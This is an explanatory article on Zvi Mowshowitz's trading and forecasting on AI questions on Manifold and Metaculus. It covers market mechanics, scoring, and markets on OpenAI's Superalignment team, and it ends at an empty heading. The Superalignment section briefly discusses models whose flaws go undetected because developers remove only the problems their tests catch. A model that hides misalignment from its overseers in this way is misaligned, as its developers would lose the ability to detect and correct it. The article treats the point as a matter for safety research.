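# Zvi Mowshowitz's use of Manifold and other prediction markets on AI questions

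## How a Manifold price is made, and when Mowshowitz expects one to be accurate

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, deals mostly with artificial intelligence. They have long used and criticized prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so readers can treat the price as a probability. Mowshowitz has traded in markets on AI questions, quoted their prices and written questions for them, often on Manifold, a site where users write their own questions and trade mainly in play money.

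Mowshowitz first became known as a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, winning the Pro Tour event in Tokyo in 2001 and entering the game's Hall of Fame in 2007. Think Like Game Designer's *Zvi Mowshowitz*, a podcast page by a former teammate, lists jobs outside the game as a sports bookmaker, a cryptocurrency trader for a hedge fund, and a quantitative trader at firms such as Jane Street. In McKenzie's 2024 interview *Bet on it*, Mowshowitz gave "rogue journalist about AI" as a current job description. James, one of Manifold's three founders, thanked Mowshowitz in the post announcing the site's launch, as one of the forecasters who had advised the team.

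### From a question to a price

A user starts a Manifold market by writing a question, setting a closing date and stating what will count as YES. Other users bet on it in mana (M), a play currency. According to Manifold's FAQ, new users get M1000 free and can buy more, but they can't turn mana back into cash. Once the answer is known, the question's author resolves the market as YES, NO or, if the truth is somewhere in between, a percentage. James admitted at the launch that an author could be dishonest. The founders still let authors resolve their own markets because this allows questions that no outside referee could settle, such as whether someone will enjoy moving to Miami. Moderators overturn resolutions in exceptional cases, and they can void a market and return the mana.

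A YES share pays M1 if the market resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO; a NO share does the opposite. One of each therefore pays M1 either way, so Manifold can issue a new pair for every M1 a bettor spends. If no other user has a standing order at the right price, the bettor trades with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares and always quotes a price. The fee for creating the question funds the pool.

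Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, written in 2022, gives the pricing rule: each trade must leave a weighted geometric mean of the two pools unchanged. With *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares in the pool, and a weight *p* set by the author's opening probability, the rule and the resulting price of YES are

*y*^*p* × *n*^(1−*p*) = *k*  and  *P* = *pn* / (*pn* + (1−*p*)*y*).

The weight lets a pool open at any probability without leaving shares over. If the rule only kept the product of the two pools constant, a market creator with M100 who wanted to open at 33% would put in 100 YES and 50 NO shares and have 50 NO shares left over. At *p* = 0.5 the formula reduces to this constant-product rule, and the price of YES is *n* / (*n* + *y*). Yes/no markets still used the weighted version in October 2025, as the Manifold user Eliza wrote in *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess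 shares* (2025).

In that simple case, the pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares, the price is 50%, and the product is 10,000. A user bets M25 on NO. The program turns the M25 into 25 YES and 25 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which now holds 125 of each. To bring the product back to 10,000, it keeps only 80 NO shares, because 125 × 80 = 10,000, and gives the other 45 to the bettor. The price of YES is now 80/205, or about 39%. The bettor has paid roughly M0.56 a share, more than the displayed M0.50, because each NO share they buy makes the next one more expensive. The fee schedule of 2022 would have taken just under M1 as well. If the market resolves NO, the bettor collects M45, a profit of M20, and the pool's 80 remaining NO shares are worth M20 less than the M100 originally put in.

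The M25 bet, a fortieth of a new user's free balance, moved the price by 11 percentage points, and would have done so whether or not the user knew anything. A bet of M200 would have moved it to 10%. If the pool had held 1,000 shares of each kind, the M25 bet would have moved the price only to 48.8%. Manifold's own toy example, which the code library *prediction_market* uses as a test, starts with a pool of 3 YES and 2 NO shares, and a bet of M1 on YES raises the price from 40% to 60%.

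Correcting a price in a thin pool also earns a trader little. Suppose the bettor was right that 39% was fair value, meaning the probability a trader believes in rather than the market price. Their 45 shares are then worth about M27.4 on average, an expected profit of less than M2.50. The site pays twice that, M5, for the first day of a betting streak. In a pool ten times the size, the same correction takes M250 and earns about M24. A wrong price in a small market can therefore survive because fixing it earns too little to be worth a trader's time.

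A user can also place a limit order, which is a standing offer to trade at a chosen price. New bets fill against these orders before they reach the pool, so one large order can hold a price in place. The pool, the open orders and the number of traders therefore all help show how much a Manifold price means.

### Does it matter that the money isn't real?

On a real-money market, a trader's stake could be earning interest elsewhere, and losing it hurts. On Manifold, the cost of capital, which is what a trader gives up by tying money up until a market resolves, is only the other bets the mana could have funded. Free daily loans against open positions reduce even that. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) reported Manifold's plan to mix play money with real-money "sweepstakes", partly because growth and revenue were weak. Manifold tried this but had given up by March 2025, when its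 chief executive told investors in a company update that usage had fallen short and that looser federal regulation now favoured competitors such as Kalshi.

The best evidence that play-money markets can work comes from Servan-Schreiber (2026), who sells them. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* recounts his wager with the economist Justin Wolfers more than twenty years ago. They entered Servan-Schreiber's play-money market NewsFutures and the real-money market TradeSports in a contest against 1,947 individual forecasters over a full American football season of more than 200 games. NewsFutures finished sixth and TradeSports eighth, which is close to a tie, but even a tie is enough to undermine the claim that forecasts need real money behind them. In four political upsets of 2016 and 2017, a later play-money market, Hypermind, was on average 16% more accurate than PredictIt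 and 17% more accurate than Betfair, though four events is a very small sample.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to Manifold. Football games have settled rules and finish the same day, which makes them a very favourable setting for a market. Servan-Schreiber also argues that when everyone starts with equal play money, traders can gain influence over the price only by being right. Manifold, however, sells mana to anyone who wants more. Play money also doesn't stop people from trading recklessly. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes a Manifold trader who borrowed heavily from other users and the site, then lost it betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Canadian Conservatives. The trader then tried to clear the debt through a false resolution and ended up M5 million in debt.

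### Mowshowitz's five conditions

Mowshowitz's essay *Prediction Markets: When Do They Work?* (2018), written years before Manifold existed, lists five things a market needs to succeed and takes most of its examples from sports betting. The list covers what attracts traders to a market and keeps them there. This affects accuracy because a price reflects only the last trader's opinion if few informed people bother to correct it.

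The event has to be well defined, even in unlikely cases. One of the first questions on Augur, a cryptocurrency betting platform, asked whether England would defeat Croatia in the World Cup. Mowshowitz saw at once that the wording didn't settle what would happen if England won in extra time, since sportsbooks normally count only regulation time. A single case like that sets traders arguing about the rules instead of the odds, and the angry ones leave. AI questions need the same care. The *Forecasting newsletter* notes that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote thorough rules for settling whether an AI had won gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

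Mowshowitz puts confidence that the winner can collect under the same heading, and the essay's opening example shows how the currency of payment can distort a price even when everyone pays. Augur's biggest market asked whether the cryptocurrency Ether would end the year above $500, and it paid out in Ether, so winnings from YES would be worth more than winnings from NO. Mowshowitz found it plausible that Ether would be worth three times as much after YES as after NO. At that ratio, a 50% chance of YES gives a fair price of 3/(3+1), or 75%. The market stood at 74%, so a reader who took the price for a probability could have been wrong by 24 points even though every trader behaved rationally. Mowshowitz's extreme case is a bet on nuclear war, where it is hard to see how the winner would get paid.

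Quick resolution matters more than outsiders expect. Bettors stake about ten times as much on one ordinary game as on the same team's total wins for the season, although the season bet offers a well-informed bettor a larger edge. Mowshowitz thinks a market that takes more than a few weeks to resolve drives people off unless it is very liquid, in which case traders can sell early and treat a long question as a short one. Even presidential election markets are thin enough that partisans find it worthwhile to move the price to get headlines.

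A related condition is that the market must be likely to resolve. Mowshowitz used to bet on whether baseball's home teams would together outscore the away teams on a given day. The edge was large, but one rained-out game cancelled every wager, and after enough cancellations Mowshowitz began to skip the market unless the potential profit was big. Conditional markets have the same problem because they void all trades if some first event fails to happen. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a void market must stay well under 50%, and far lower if the wait is long.

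The fourth condition is limited hidden information. An outsider who sees a price that looks wrong must wonder what other traders know, and the prudent response is not to trade, which keeps the outsider's own analysis out of the price. This weakens a common argument for letting insiders trade, even though each insider's trade does bring the price nearer the truth. A market on the first season of the television show *Survivor* failed once the production crew found out about it. Mowshowitz calls important hidden information "an outright veto" unless the market has a great deal of natural trading.

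Last, there must be disagreement and interest, or in the essay's poker terms, a sucker at the table. Someone has to be willing to trade at a slightly bad price, such as an airline hedging its fuel, a fan backing a team or a person who is simply mistaken. *The Cost Of Efficient Markets*, a blog post prompted by Mowshowitz's reviews of market prices, argues that stock analysts are paid from a tiny share of the vast sums that index investors put in without thinking. Prediction markets have no such flow of money, so the author expects them to depend on people who forecast because they enjoy it. That is a pessimistic view of real-money markets, but it describes Manifold fairly well.

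### What a subsidy can repair

The economist Robin Hanson, a leading advocate of prediction markets, replied that the five conditions describe a market funded by its traders, and that a sponsor's money would make a lot more possible. Mowshowitz partly agreed, writing in *Subsidizing Prediction Markets* (2018) that a subsidy meets the fifth condition almost by definition, since the sponsor becomes the sucker, and that a large enough prize will tempt people to trade even when the other four aren't met. But good rules cost a sponsor far less than paying traders to put up with bad ones. A sponsor can pay winners as soon as an event is over, release capital once a trader has locked in a profit, and compensate traders whose market is voided.

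Long waits are harder to solve with money. No subsidy can make a twenty-year question resolve sooner, but liquidity helps, because someone who buys at 50% and sees the price at 75% a year later can sell. Hidden information is costly too. Mowshowitz would normally direct the money to outsiders, so that insiders can win it from someone other than the sponsor. Where insiders know the answer and outsiders would add only noise, paying the insiders directly may be better.

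For thin markets, the essay recommends a deliberately "dumb" market maker with published rules. It might offer $1,000 on each side, buying at 48% and selling at 53%, and raise both prices by two points when someone buys 40% of what it has for sale. The most it can lose is the cost of moving the odds all the way to 0% or 100%. Manifold's program is similar in that it is predictable, always open, and can lose no more than its pool. Some of the subsidy can be lost, however. Multiple-choice markets fix *p* at 0.5, and in Eliza's worked example, with three answers at 80%, 10% and 10%, adding M1000 raised the pool's value by only M377.

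### Two questions about AI

Suppose a market asks whether a named company will release a named model before the end of next month. Its creator needs a paragraph to say whether a limited preview counts and what happens if the name changes. The market resolves within weeks, traders can profit from either answer, and many people have opinions. Its weakness is that company staff know the schedule. Manifold told its investors that a significant fraction of its active users came from firms including OpenAI and Anthropic. Read strictly, Mowshowitz's veto on hidden information would rule this market out. The veto probably matters less on Manifold, where an outsider who loses to an engineer loses only mana and the engineer wins nothing spendable. The price can therefore be quite good, though a trader who sees it jump for no public reason should assume that somebody has inside information.

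The yearly forecasting questions on which Mowshowitz publishes trades are harder because traders may have to wait up to twelve months. Human extinction by 2100 is an extreme case. People disagree about it fiercely, nobody has useful inside information, and an author could define the event well enough. But traders would wait more than seventy years, and a YES could never pay, because no one would be left to resolve the market or spend the winnings. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* gives "Will all humans die by AI" as its example of a question that can never resolve. Moderators may remove such a market from the site's rankings and withhold the house subsidy, which is otherwise M20 of liquidity for each of the first 50 traders. The FAQ restricts loans to ranked markets, so traders may also be unable to borrow against their positions. A private sponsor could still provide liquidity,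 and traders could then buy and sell as opinion shifted, but they would be betting on what the next trader will think, and only NO could pay out at the end.

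## Betting against the price: the yearly forecasting questions on AI

In December 2022 the writer Scott Alexander announced fifty questions about the coming year, as a common standard for comparing forecasters and forecasting sites. Alexander had already published yearly predictions on the blog Slate Star Codex and later on Astral Codex Ten, and the announcement names Mowshowitz among the people who had joined in (SSC Podcast, 2022). Manifold opened a market on each question. In February 2023 Mowshowitz went through the list in a format they call buy/sell/hold, stating whether to buy, sell or hold at the market price. In January 2024 they did the same with a new list. Most of the questions concern wars, elections, the economy and rockets, and only a few concern AI. Mowshowitz trades them all by the same rules.

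### How Mowshowitz sizes a trade

Mowshowitz starts by estimating the fair probability of an event. They gave an AI a 10% chance of winning a coding contest in 2024, when Manifold's price was 16%. They bought enough NO to lower the price to 14%, then entered 10% on Metaculus, a forecasting site that collects and scores probabilities without trading.

Mowshowitz stops betting early partly because the price is itself evidence. In 2024 they thought it 80% likely that the US government would loosen its legal classification of cannabis, then saw a price of 34%. They bought only until the price reached 40%, but forecast 55% on Metaculus, where a forecast ties up no mana and so can be closer to what they believe. Waiting also helps because a price that one trader has pushed down often drifts back up, and the trader can then sell again. Mowshowitz thought it a mistake to make big moves in January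 when they would have chances to add to their bets all year. Where they have little conviction, they bet about M10 so that the market stays listed in their portfolio.

With unlikely events, Mowshowitz expects the price to be too high for two separate reasons. One is longshot bias, the tendency of markets to overprice such events. People like predicting dramatic changes, and a question about one specific possibility draws attention to it. The other is cost of capital. Suppose the true chance of an event is *q* and traders want a return of *r* on mana they tie up until the end of the year. A NO share costs 1 − *P* and pays 1 − *q* on average, so buying NO is worthwhile only if

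*P* ≥ 1 − (1 − *q*)/(1 + *r*).

If *q* is 2% and *r* is 5%, selling is worthwhile only once the price reaches 6.7%, and buying YES is worthwhile only if the price is below *q*/(1 + *r*), or 1.9%. A trader who knows the true chance is 2% has no reason to trade between those two prices, and almost all of that range is above 2%.

This explains why Mowshowitz mostly bets NO on unlikely events, and why those bets are small. When Manifold gave a 7% chance that regulators would withdraw the weight-loss drug semaglutide, Mowshowitz thought 2% or 3% was right but sold only until the price fell to 5%, citing capital costs. A 2023 bet of M100 on NO, at a price near 4%, earned M4 in more than ten months. Mowshowitz is reluctant to buy YES on a long shot even when their own estimate is above the price. Near-certain events are underpriced for the same reason, so buying YES at 90% is the same trade as buying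 NO on a long shot.

### The AI bets of 2023

Mowshowitz's safest AI bet was on *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?*, a Metaculus question that also ran on Manifold. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was misbehaving at the time, but Mowshowitz didn't believe this would make OpenAI or Microsoft hold back. Mowshowitz bet M500 on YES, which raised the price to 91%, and made M58. Looking back, they thought the price should have been above 95%.

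Mowshowitz made more on a question about whether AI would generate videos at least ten seconds long. They put M1000 on YES, which moved the price to 85%, and estimated fair value in the low 90s. The only real risk they saw was that Alexander, as judge, would call the videos too poor to count. The question did not require the video generators to be good, and the bet won M200 even though Mowshowitz found that year's generators disappointing and rather useless.

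The clearest mistake was on Metaculus' *In 2023 will AI win a programming competition?*, another question with a Manifold market. Progress was fast, companies had money and a motive to stage such a win, and a report in a major news outlet would be enough to settle the question. Mowshowitz's gut estimate was at least 50%, and they bought M100 of YES, which raised the price to 42%. The question resolved NO, they lost M74, and they called themselves clearly wrong. Of their AI bets, this one also fits their own rules least well, since they bought YES on an event priced as unlikely, largely because AI in general was moving quickly.

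Mowshowitz lost M153 betting on whether a deepfake would deceive people and cause real damage. Voice cloning was already very good, but the best-known case was fake pornography that viewers knew was fake, so Mowshowitz suspected that something was slowing the harm. They estimated a 35% chance, the same as Metaculus, and bet M200 on NO, leaving the price at 39%. The market hovered around 90% until the end because traders weren't sure how it would resolve, then resolved YES. Mowshowitz didn't contest the resolution but couldn't tell which article had counted or who had been harmed.

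The last of these bets concerned Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), which depended on whether an AI could draw exactly what a prompt described, to the satisfaction of Edwin Chen, the bet's judge. Alexander had claimed victory early. Mowshowitz agreed with Chen that a raven on someone's head doesn't count as a raven on their shoulder, and noticed that Chen seemed to apply a much stricter standard than Alexander. Mowshowitz put M270 on NO, filling an order at 71%. At the end of the year, they tried the five prompts on OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3 and got one clear success and one arguable one. Manifold was still at 62%, and the Metaculus crowd was at 90% when its question closed. Metaculus resolved it NO in January 2024. If Manifold's market resolved the same way and Mowshowitz had kept the shares, the M270 would have returned about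 M930, a far larger profit than on the other AI bets.

Without that bet, the remaining four come to two wins, two losses and a profit of M31. A bet against self-driving cars coping with rush hour added M73. These sums are too small to show that Mowshowitz knew more about AI progress than other traders. In the video and image bets, Mowshowitz's advantage came from studying the rules and the judge carefully. They admitted that a large share of their bigger losses on Manifold came from misreading a question or missing something obvious.

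### Thirty wins and twelve losses

Across all subjects, Mowshowitz made money in 30 markets and lost it in 12. His average win and average loss were both M185, for a profit of about M3,330. Someone who only bets on favourites will usually win too, so he calculated from the starting prices that a trader with no edge would have won about 58% of these bets, compared with his 71%.

If each bet had a 58% chance and all 42 were independent, the expected number of wins would be 24.4, with a standard deviation of √(42 × 0.58 × 0.42), or 3.2. Thirty wins is about 1.8 standard deviations above that. By luck alone, Mowshowitz would do at least this well roughly one time in twenty. The true probability is slightly lower, because the prices ranged from long shots to favourites above 80%, and the number of wins varies less with such a mix than with 42 identical bets.

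The correlation between their bets probably matters more, though, and it counts against them. Their best results came from betting that events the market already thought unlikely were even less likely, and almost none of those events happened. One big shock could have caused several of them at once. Mowshowitz made the same point about 2023 being a calm year outside AI, and assumed that they had been lucky. The 30 wins also include the effect of every later trade, which they called an unfair advantage, while the 58% comes from the starting prices. A trader who can add to a good position in October can't be compared directly with a forecaster who answers once in January.

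How hard Manifold was to beat that year also matters. In Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), Alexander compared Manifold's prices with the forecasts of about 3,300 people who had answered the same questions. The prices would have placed in the 89th percentile, below a plain average of all the participants (95th) and Metaculus (99.5th). Alexander was surprised to find that the median answer of 150 randomly chosen participants would also have beaten the market. Mowshowitz had the Metaculus forecast next to the Manifold price when they traded, and often moved the price towards it. Some of their profit may have come from trusting Metaculus when the two sites disagreed.

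### The blind forecasts of 2024

Mowshowitz concluded from the 2023 result that they had been too timid about disagreeing with the market. For 2024 they added a blind forecast, writing down a probability before looking at any prediction market on the question. They could still look up facts and check financial markets. Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024) made this practical, because the site hid the crowd's forecast until 1 February, after contest entries had closed on 21 January.

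The list had four questions on AI:

| Question | Blind forecast | Manifold price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024? | 10% | 16% | NO |
| Will OpenAI publish information describing Q* (Q-Star) in 2024? | 35% | 26% | NO |
| Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI's Superalignment team at the end of 2024? | 60% | 60% | NO |
| Will anyone in the US Congress introduce a bill in 2024 to limit the use of large language models? | none | not quoted | YES |

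Mowshowitz kept a view that differed from the market's only on the coding contest. A year after giving a similar event at least a 50% chance, they argued that an AI performing at the 85th percentile was more than a year away from beating everyone. RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024), the Metaculus version, resolved NO. According to Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*, the best AI rating at the end of 2024 was 2727, from OpenAI's o3, and the best human rating was 3985. The gap closed quickly after that. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, about the school programming olympiad, resolved YES with a deadline at the end of 2025, after a version with a deadline one year earlier had resolved NO.

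Metaculus' *Will OpenAI publish information describing Q\* (Q-Star) in 2024?* (2024) was about Q*, the rumoured name of a research breakthrough at OpenAI. Mowshowitz reasoned that the company published little and would keep quiet about anything important, but that it wouldn't take much information to count as a description. After seeing the price, they decided they hadn't allowed enough for the rumour being false, and adopted 26% as their own estimate. They bought the minimum amount of YES to keep track of the market, expecting to be on the NO side by midyear. The question resolved NO, but the technology may have been released anyway. Traders commenting on Manifold's *Is OpenAI's Q\* real?* pointed out that Reuters had linked Q* to a project called Strawberry, which the traders identified with OpenAI's model o1. OpenAI hadn't confirmed the connection.

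Mowshowitz treated the third question as a bet on whether Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would stay after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Mowshowitz guessed that Sutskever expected very powerful AI soon and would want to be at the company where it mattered, and gave a 60% chance, exactly matching the market. Later in January, a trader on Manifold's *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI's Superalignment team* posted an interview in which Altman wasn't sure of Sutskever's exact status. Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever announced their departure on 14 May. The team's other leader, Jan Leike, also resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team, according to Quartz. The rules required Sutskever to be leading the team, or a renamed successor, on 1 January 2025, so the answer was NO.

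The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, and lower is better. Because all three questions resolved NO, the score here is the average of the squared forecasts, which is 0.164 for Mowshowitz's blind numbers and 0.151 for the market. Guessing 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The market did slightly better because its advantage on Q* was larger than its disadvantage on the coding contest. But Mowshowitz had already abandoned the 35% forecast on Q* before entering anything on Metaculus. They didn't state what they entered for Sutskever, but if it was 60%, their revised forecasts score 0.146, slightly better than the market. Three questions are far too few to show which forecasts were better.

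The fourth question is missing because Mowshowitz overlooked it. They had read that there were 37 questions but found only 36, and asked readers to send the wording of the missing one without giving anything away. Readers did, and one who worked at Metaculus added a link, but the published post still has the request instead of a forecast. Metaculus' *Will a member of the United States Congress introduce legislation* (2024) resolved YES on 19 March 2024, with the crowd's forecast at only 56%. The same question for the previous year had resolved NO. Of the four AI questions, it was the only one on which a general preference for NO would have hurt.

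### The Hard Fork predictions

Mowshowitz also went through predictions for 2024 from the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, but found a convenient list only on Manifold, next to the prices, and so couldn't forecast them blind. Mowshowitz repeatedly complained about vague wording.

One market gave a 36% chance that Google would "mostly catch up" to OpenAI in the quality of its language models and neutralize ChatGPT's lead. Mowshowitz first sold a little because Google was still well behind. Then they considered how disappointing ChatGPT had become, with its long caveats and lists, and how often they now felt tempted to use Google's Bard. They raised their estimate to about 45%, reversed the trade and bought until the price reached 37%. They also saw at least a 10% chance that there would be no clear winner. Google could match OpenAI's models and still have far fewer users, and the question includes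 no rule for weighing the two.

The market price was 51% on a "lawless" chatbot reaching 10 million daily users, and Mowshowitz put the fair value at about 40%. To qualify, the chatbot had to answer practically any sexual or violent request. Mowshowitz thought people underestimated how toxic such a product would be, and doubted that anyone would train a model for it. Mowshowitz accepted the 90% price on OpenAI starting to train GPT-5.

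On the other AI questions, they again had strong opinions but made small trades. They put the chance of white-collar workers unionizing against automation at 10% at most and sold the market down from 20% to 18%. They estimated the chance of AI-generated "sludge" beating digital media companies to advertising money at about 50% and sold from 67% to 63%. They refused to trade on whether the US election would be full of synthetic media that mostly didn't matter, expecting that they would judge it NO and that the podcast's co-host, Casey Newton, would judge it YES.

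This vagueness makes the predictions difficult to score even afterwards. The GPT-5 question depends on when training began, which is an internal company date. OpenAI announced the model on 7 August 2025, according to Metaculus (2023), but that doesn't establish when training began. A score on the Google question would mostly reflect how the judge interpreted "neutralize".

### Mowshowitz against other forecasters

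The most direct outside comparison covers the whole 2024 list. In Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest Halfway Review* (2024), a blogger who had entered the contest estimated how several sets of forecasts would score. Only five questions had resolved by then, so the blogger treated the crowd's current forecast, *p*, as the true probability. A forecast *f* then has an expected Brier score of

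*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

Mowshowitz's blind forecasts scored 0.183, the blogger's 0.176, and the crowd's forecasts from the contest deadline 0.167. The first term is the same for everyone, so the scores differ only because of how far each forecaster was from the crowd's opinion in mid-2024. This favours the crowd, whose earlier forecasts came from many of the same people, and penalizes anyone who was right before the crowd was.

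Mowshowitz was slightly behind the blogger at midyear, but the gap is too small to mean much. On the three AI questions that both answered, Mowshowitz did slightly better, scoring 0.164 against 0.173 for the blogger's forecasts of 24%, 46% and 50%. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports that the blogger finished 2024 in 138th place out of 2,087, with a Brier score of 0.21, so trailing slightly at midyear was not a bad result.

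The comparison leaves out Mowshowitz's worst blind forecast. They gave NASA's crewed Artemis II mission an 85% chance of approaching the moon in 2024, only minutes after first hearing of it, and then found Manifold at 17%. Metaculus dropped the question after NASA abandoned the date. Including it would have raised Mowshowitz's average from 0.183 to about 0.20. But after seeing the price, they entered 22% on Metaculus, and they had asked anyone comparing them with other forecasters to use their Metaculus entries. Those entries are Mowshowitz's actual advice, but Entropic Thoughts scored only the blind forecasts, which test what Mowshowitz knows without help.

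Starting from a market price and then adjusting it can work very well. According to Astral Codex Ten, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, did this in the 2023 contest. Karger compared Manifold's prices with the forecasts of people who had done well in earlier tournaments, and adjusted the prices where the two strongly disagreed. Only four of 4,215 entries scored higher. One good year is still weak evidence of skill. Five of the fifteen top scorers from 2022 entered again in 2023, and on average they finished in the 88th percentile.

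More years of forecasts would help settle how good a forecaster Mowshowitz is, but they don't appear to have published a full set for 2025 or 2026. In January 2024 they were already losing interest in elections, especially foreign ones, and wanted more questions about AI. The contest has continued, and Peter Wildeford, who placed 20th in 2022 and 12th in one division in 2023, came first of 2,975 entrants in the 2025 edition, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*.

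## What a price means when the outcome could be catastrophe

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence, or getting an AI much smarter than humans to follow human intent. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Manifold users opened markets on whether the team would succeed, and Mowshowitz traded in two of them. These questions differ from the ones on the yearly lists because a mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone, including the traders and the judge.

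### A market on the team's own verdict

One market was to resolve according to the team's own conclusion. Mowshowitz bet M25 on NO, which lowered the price by one point, apparently to about 15%. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) discusses that figure. The stake was tiny compared with their bets on GPT-4 and AI video that year. Mowshowitz wrote that the bet was not a criticism of the team and that a 15% chance of real success would be wonderful.

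YES would pay out if the team declared success, even if the declaration was wrong. Mowshowitz worried most that the team or OpenAI would wrongly believe it had solved the problem, because OpenAI would then build the system. Mowshowitz therefore called the NO bet largely a bet on the team, particularly on "their ability to not fool themselves". It was also a bet that the problem was too hard to solve in four years.

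Suppose, for example, there is a 5% chance that the team solves the problem and declares success, and a 10% chance that it fails but declares success anyway. The fair price is then 15%, although the chance of a real solution is only 5%. If the team declared success, the chance that it was right would be one in three. A rise in the price to 25% could mean that real success had become three times as likely or that false success had become twice as likely, and a reader couldn't tell which from the price. Mowshowitz said they would happily accept a 0.1% chance of success if in the other 99.9% of cases everyone knew that the project had failed and had found many ways not to align an AI. The price in that case would be near zero.

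The chance of a false success depended on how the team would check its work. OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level AI researcher, set it to work on alignment, and search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Mowshowitz objected that developers who remove every problem their tests detect select for problems the tests miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher known for pessimism, asked Leike how the team would know if it was failing. Leike said one sign would be how well the alignment of GPT-5 went. Mowshowitz thought relying on this could be a fatal mistake, because a method that works on GPT-5 can still fail on something much smarter.

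Leike replied in the comments that the danger depends on how heavily developers select among models. If the researchers who examine a model's internal workings see only one model a week and pass or fail it, they leak at most one bit of information a week about how their tools work. The team also planned to deliberately train flaws into models to test whether its methods found them. And OpenAI had said in its announcement that a solution must come with evidence that would convince the machine learning community. These are good reasons to assign a lower probability to false success. But the team would still have to run its tests on weaker systems and infer from them what a superintelligence would do.

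### Choosing a different judge

Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* used Yudkowsky's opinion instead. Its creator confirmed that the core challenges meant those Yudkowsky saw, even if OpenAI saw different ones. This removes most of the risk of paying out on a false success, but a real solution that Yudkowsky refused to accept would count as NO. If the team's market stood at 15% and Yudkowsky's at 2%, to invent numbers again, the gap would mostly measure the chance that the team declares success and Yudkowsky disagrees. One trader wrote that they couldn't think of an uncertain market that deserved a lower price.

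A trader also asked what would happen if Yudkowsky were dead, and the creator answered that the market would be void. The price is therefore conditional on Yudkowsky being alive to judge, and it excludes the cases in which a false success had already killed everyone.

Other questions depend on what OpenAI says. *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023) opened on Metaculus on the day the team was announced, with a deadline of 30 June 2027. In mid-2026 the forecast was 1%, from 218 forecasters. The question stayed open after the team ended because anyone at the company could still make the announcement.

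A stricter version, Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align*, resolves YES only if OpenAI's leaders unanimously agree that they are at least 95% confident. If they are less sure but think their method is a good enough bet to try, it resolves NO. A low price therefore wouldn't reassure anyone worried about a reckless launch, because the market would also resolve NO if OpenAI went ahead with 80% confidence. Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* covers an admission of failure after 2027, and traders gave it 23% in July 2025. Both markets would resolve NO if OpenAI said nothing.

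Alexander noticed the same difficulty in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), where he described one OpenAI market as a mix of what would happen and what a company would claim had happened. Such a market can still help someone who wants to forecast the claim. But a company's staff can influence the claim more easily than they can solve the problem, and they may have commercial reasons to do so.

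### How the Superalignment markets ended

Mowshowitz also bought some YES in what they called "Khoja's market", because they thought an incremental but significant breakthrough was likely. This is almost certainly Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, since a commenter there addresses the person defending the rules as Khoja. The deadline was the start of 2027. OpenAI would have to announce the breakthrough and show evidence, but could keep the technical details secret.

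The standard for YES was much higher than the title suggests. The creator wanted something roughly as important for alignment as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was for deep learning. One example was finding the circuit that GPT-3 uses for addition, explaining how it forms during training, and editing the model so that it makes chosen errors. A commenter said they would have bet YES from the title but thought the standard very high. Another doubted that the addition example would help solve alignment at all. Mowshowitz had looked at the details before buying, but it is hard to call an advance comparable to the transformer "incremental", so this looks like a poor trade even without hindsight.

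The market resolved without reference to the transformer or GPT-3, because its rules required a NO resolution if the team dissolved or significantly reorganized before announcing a breakthrough. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and the market, which had 163 traders, resolved NO on 17 May. Yudkowsky's market, which had a similar rule, resolved NO three days later, after its creator accepted a retweet by Yudkowsky as sufficient evidence of Yudkowsky's opinion.

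It is unclear how the market on the team's own verdict resolved. NO is the natural answer, because a team that no longer exists can't declare success, and at that price Mowshowitz's M25 would have earned between M4 and M5. But that win would be almost no evidence about whether their argument was right. The team broke up about three years before its deadline, before judging its own solution, so nobody learned whether it would have fooled itself. It also never made a full four-year attempt at the problem. Fortune (2024) reported, citing about six people familiar with the matter, that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised.

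That report is stronger evidence against Mowshowitz's judgement of OpenAI than the NO resolution is for their view of alignment. In July 2023 they had called the promise "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower". They warned that OpenAI might redirect the work towards making AI more capable, and their praise depended on the company spending the resources on superalignment. Still, they bought YES in a market that would resolve NO if there was a reorganization. The safety researcher Oliver Habryka was more sceptical at the time, arguing that the promise was weak evidence of concern about superintelligence because better control of AI was commercially useful anyway.

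### In which worlds can a trader spend the winnings?

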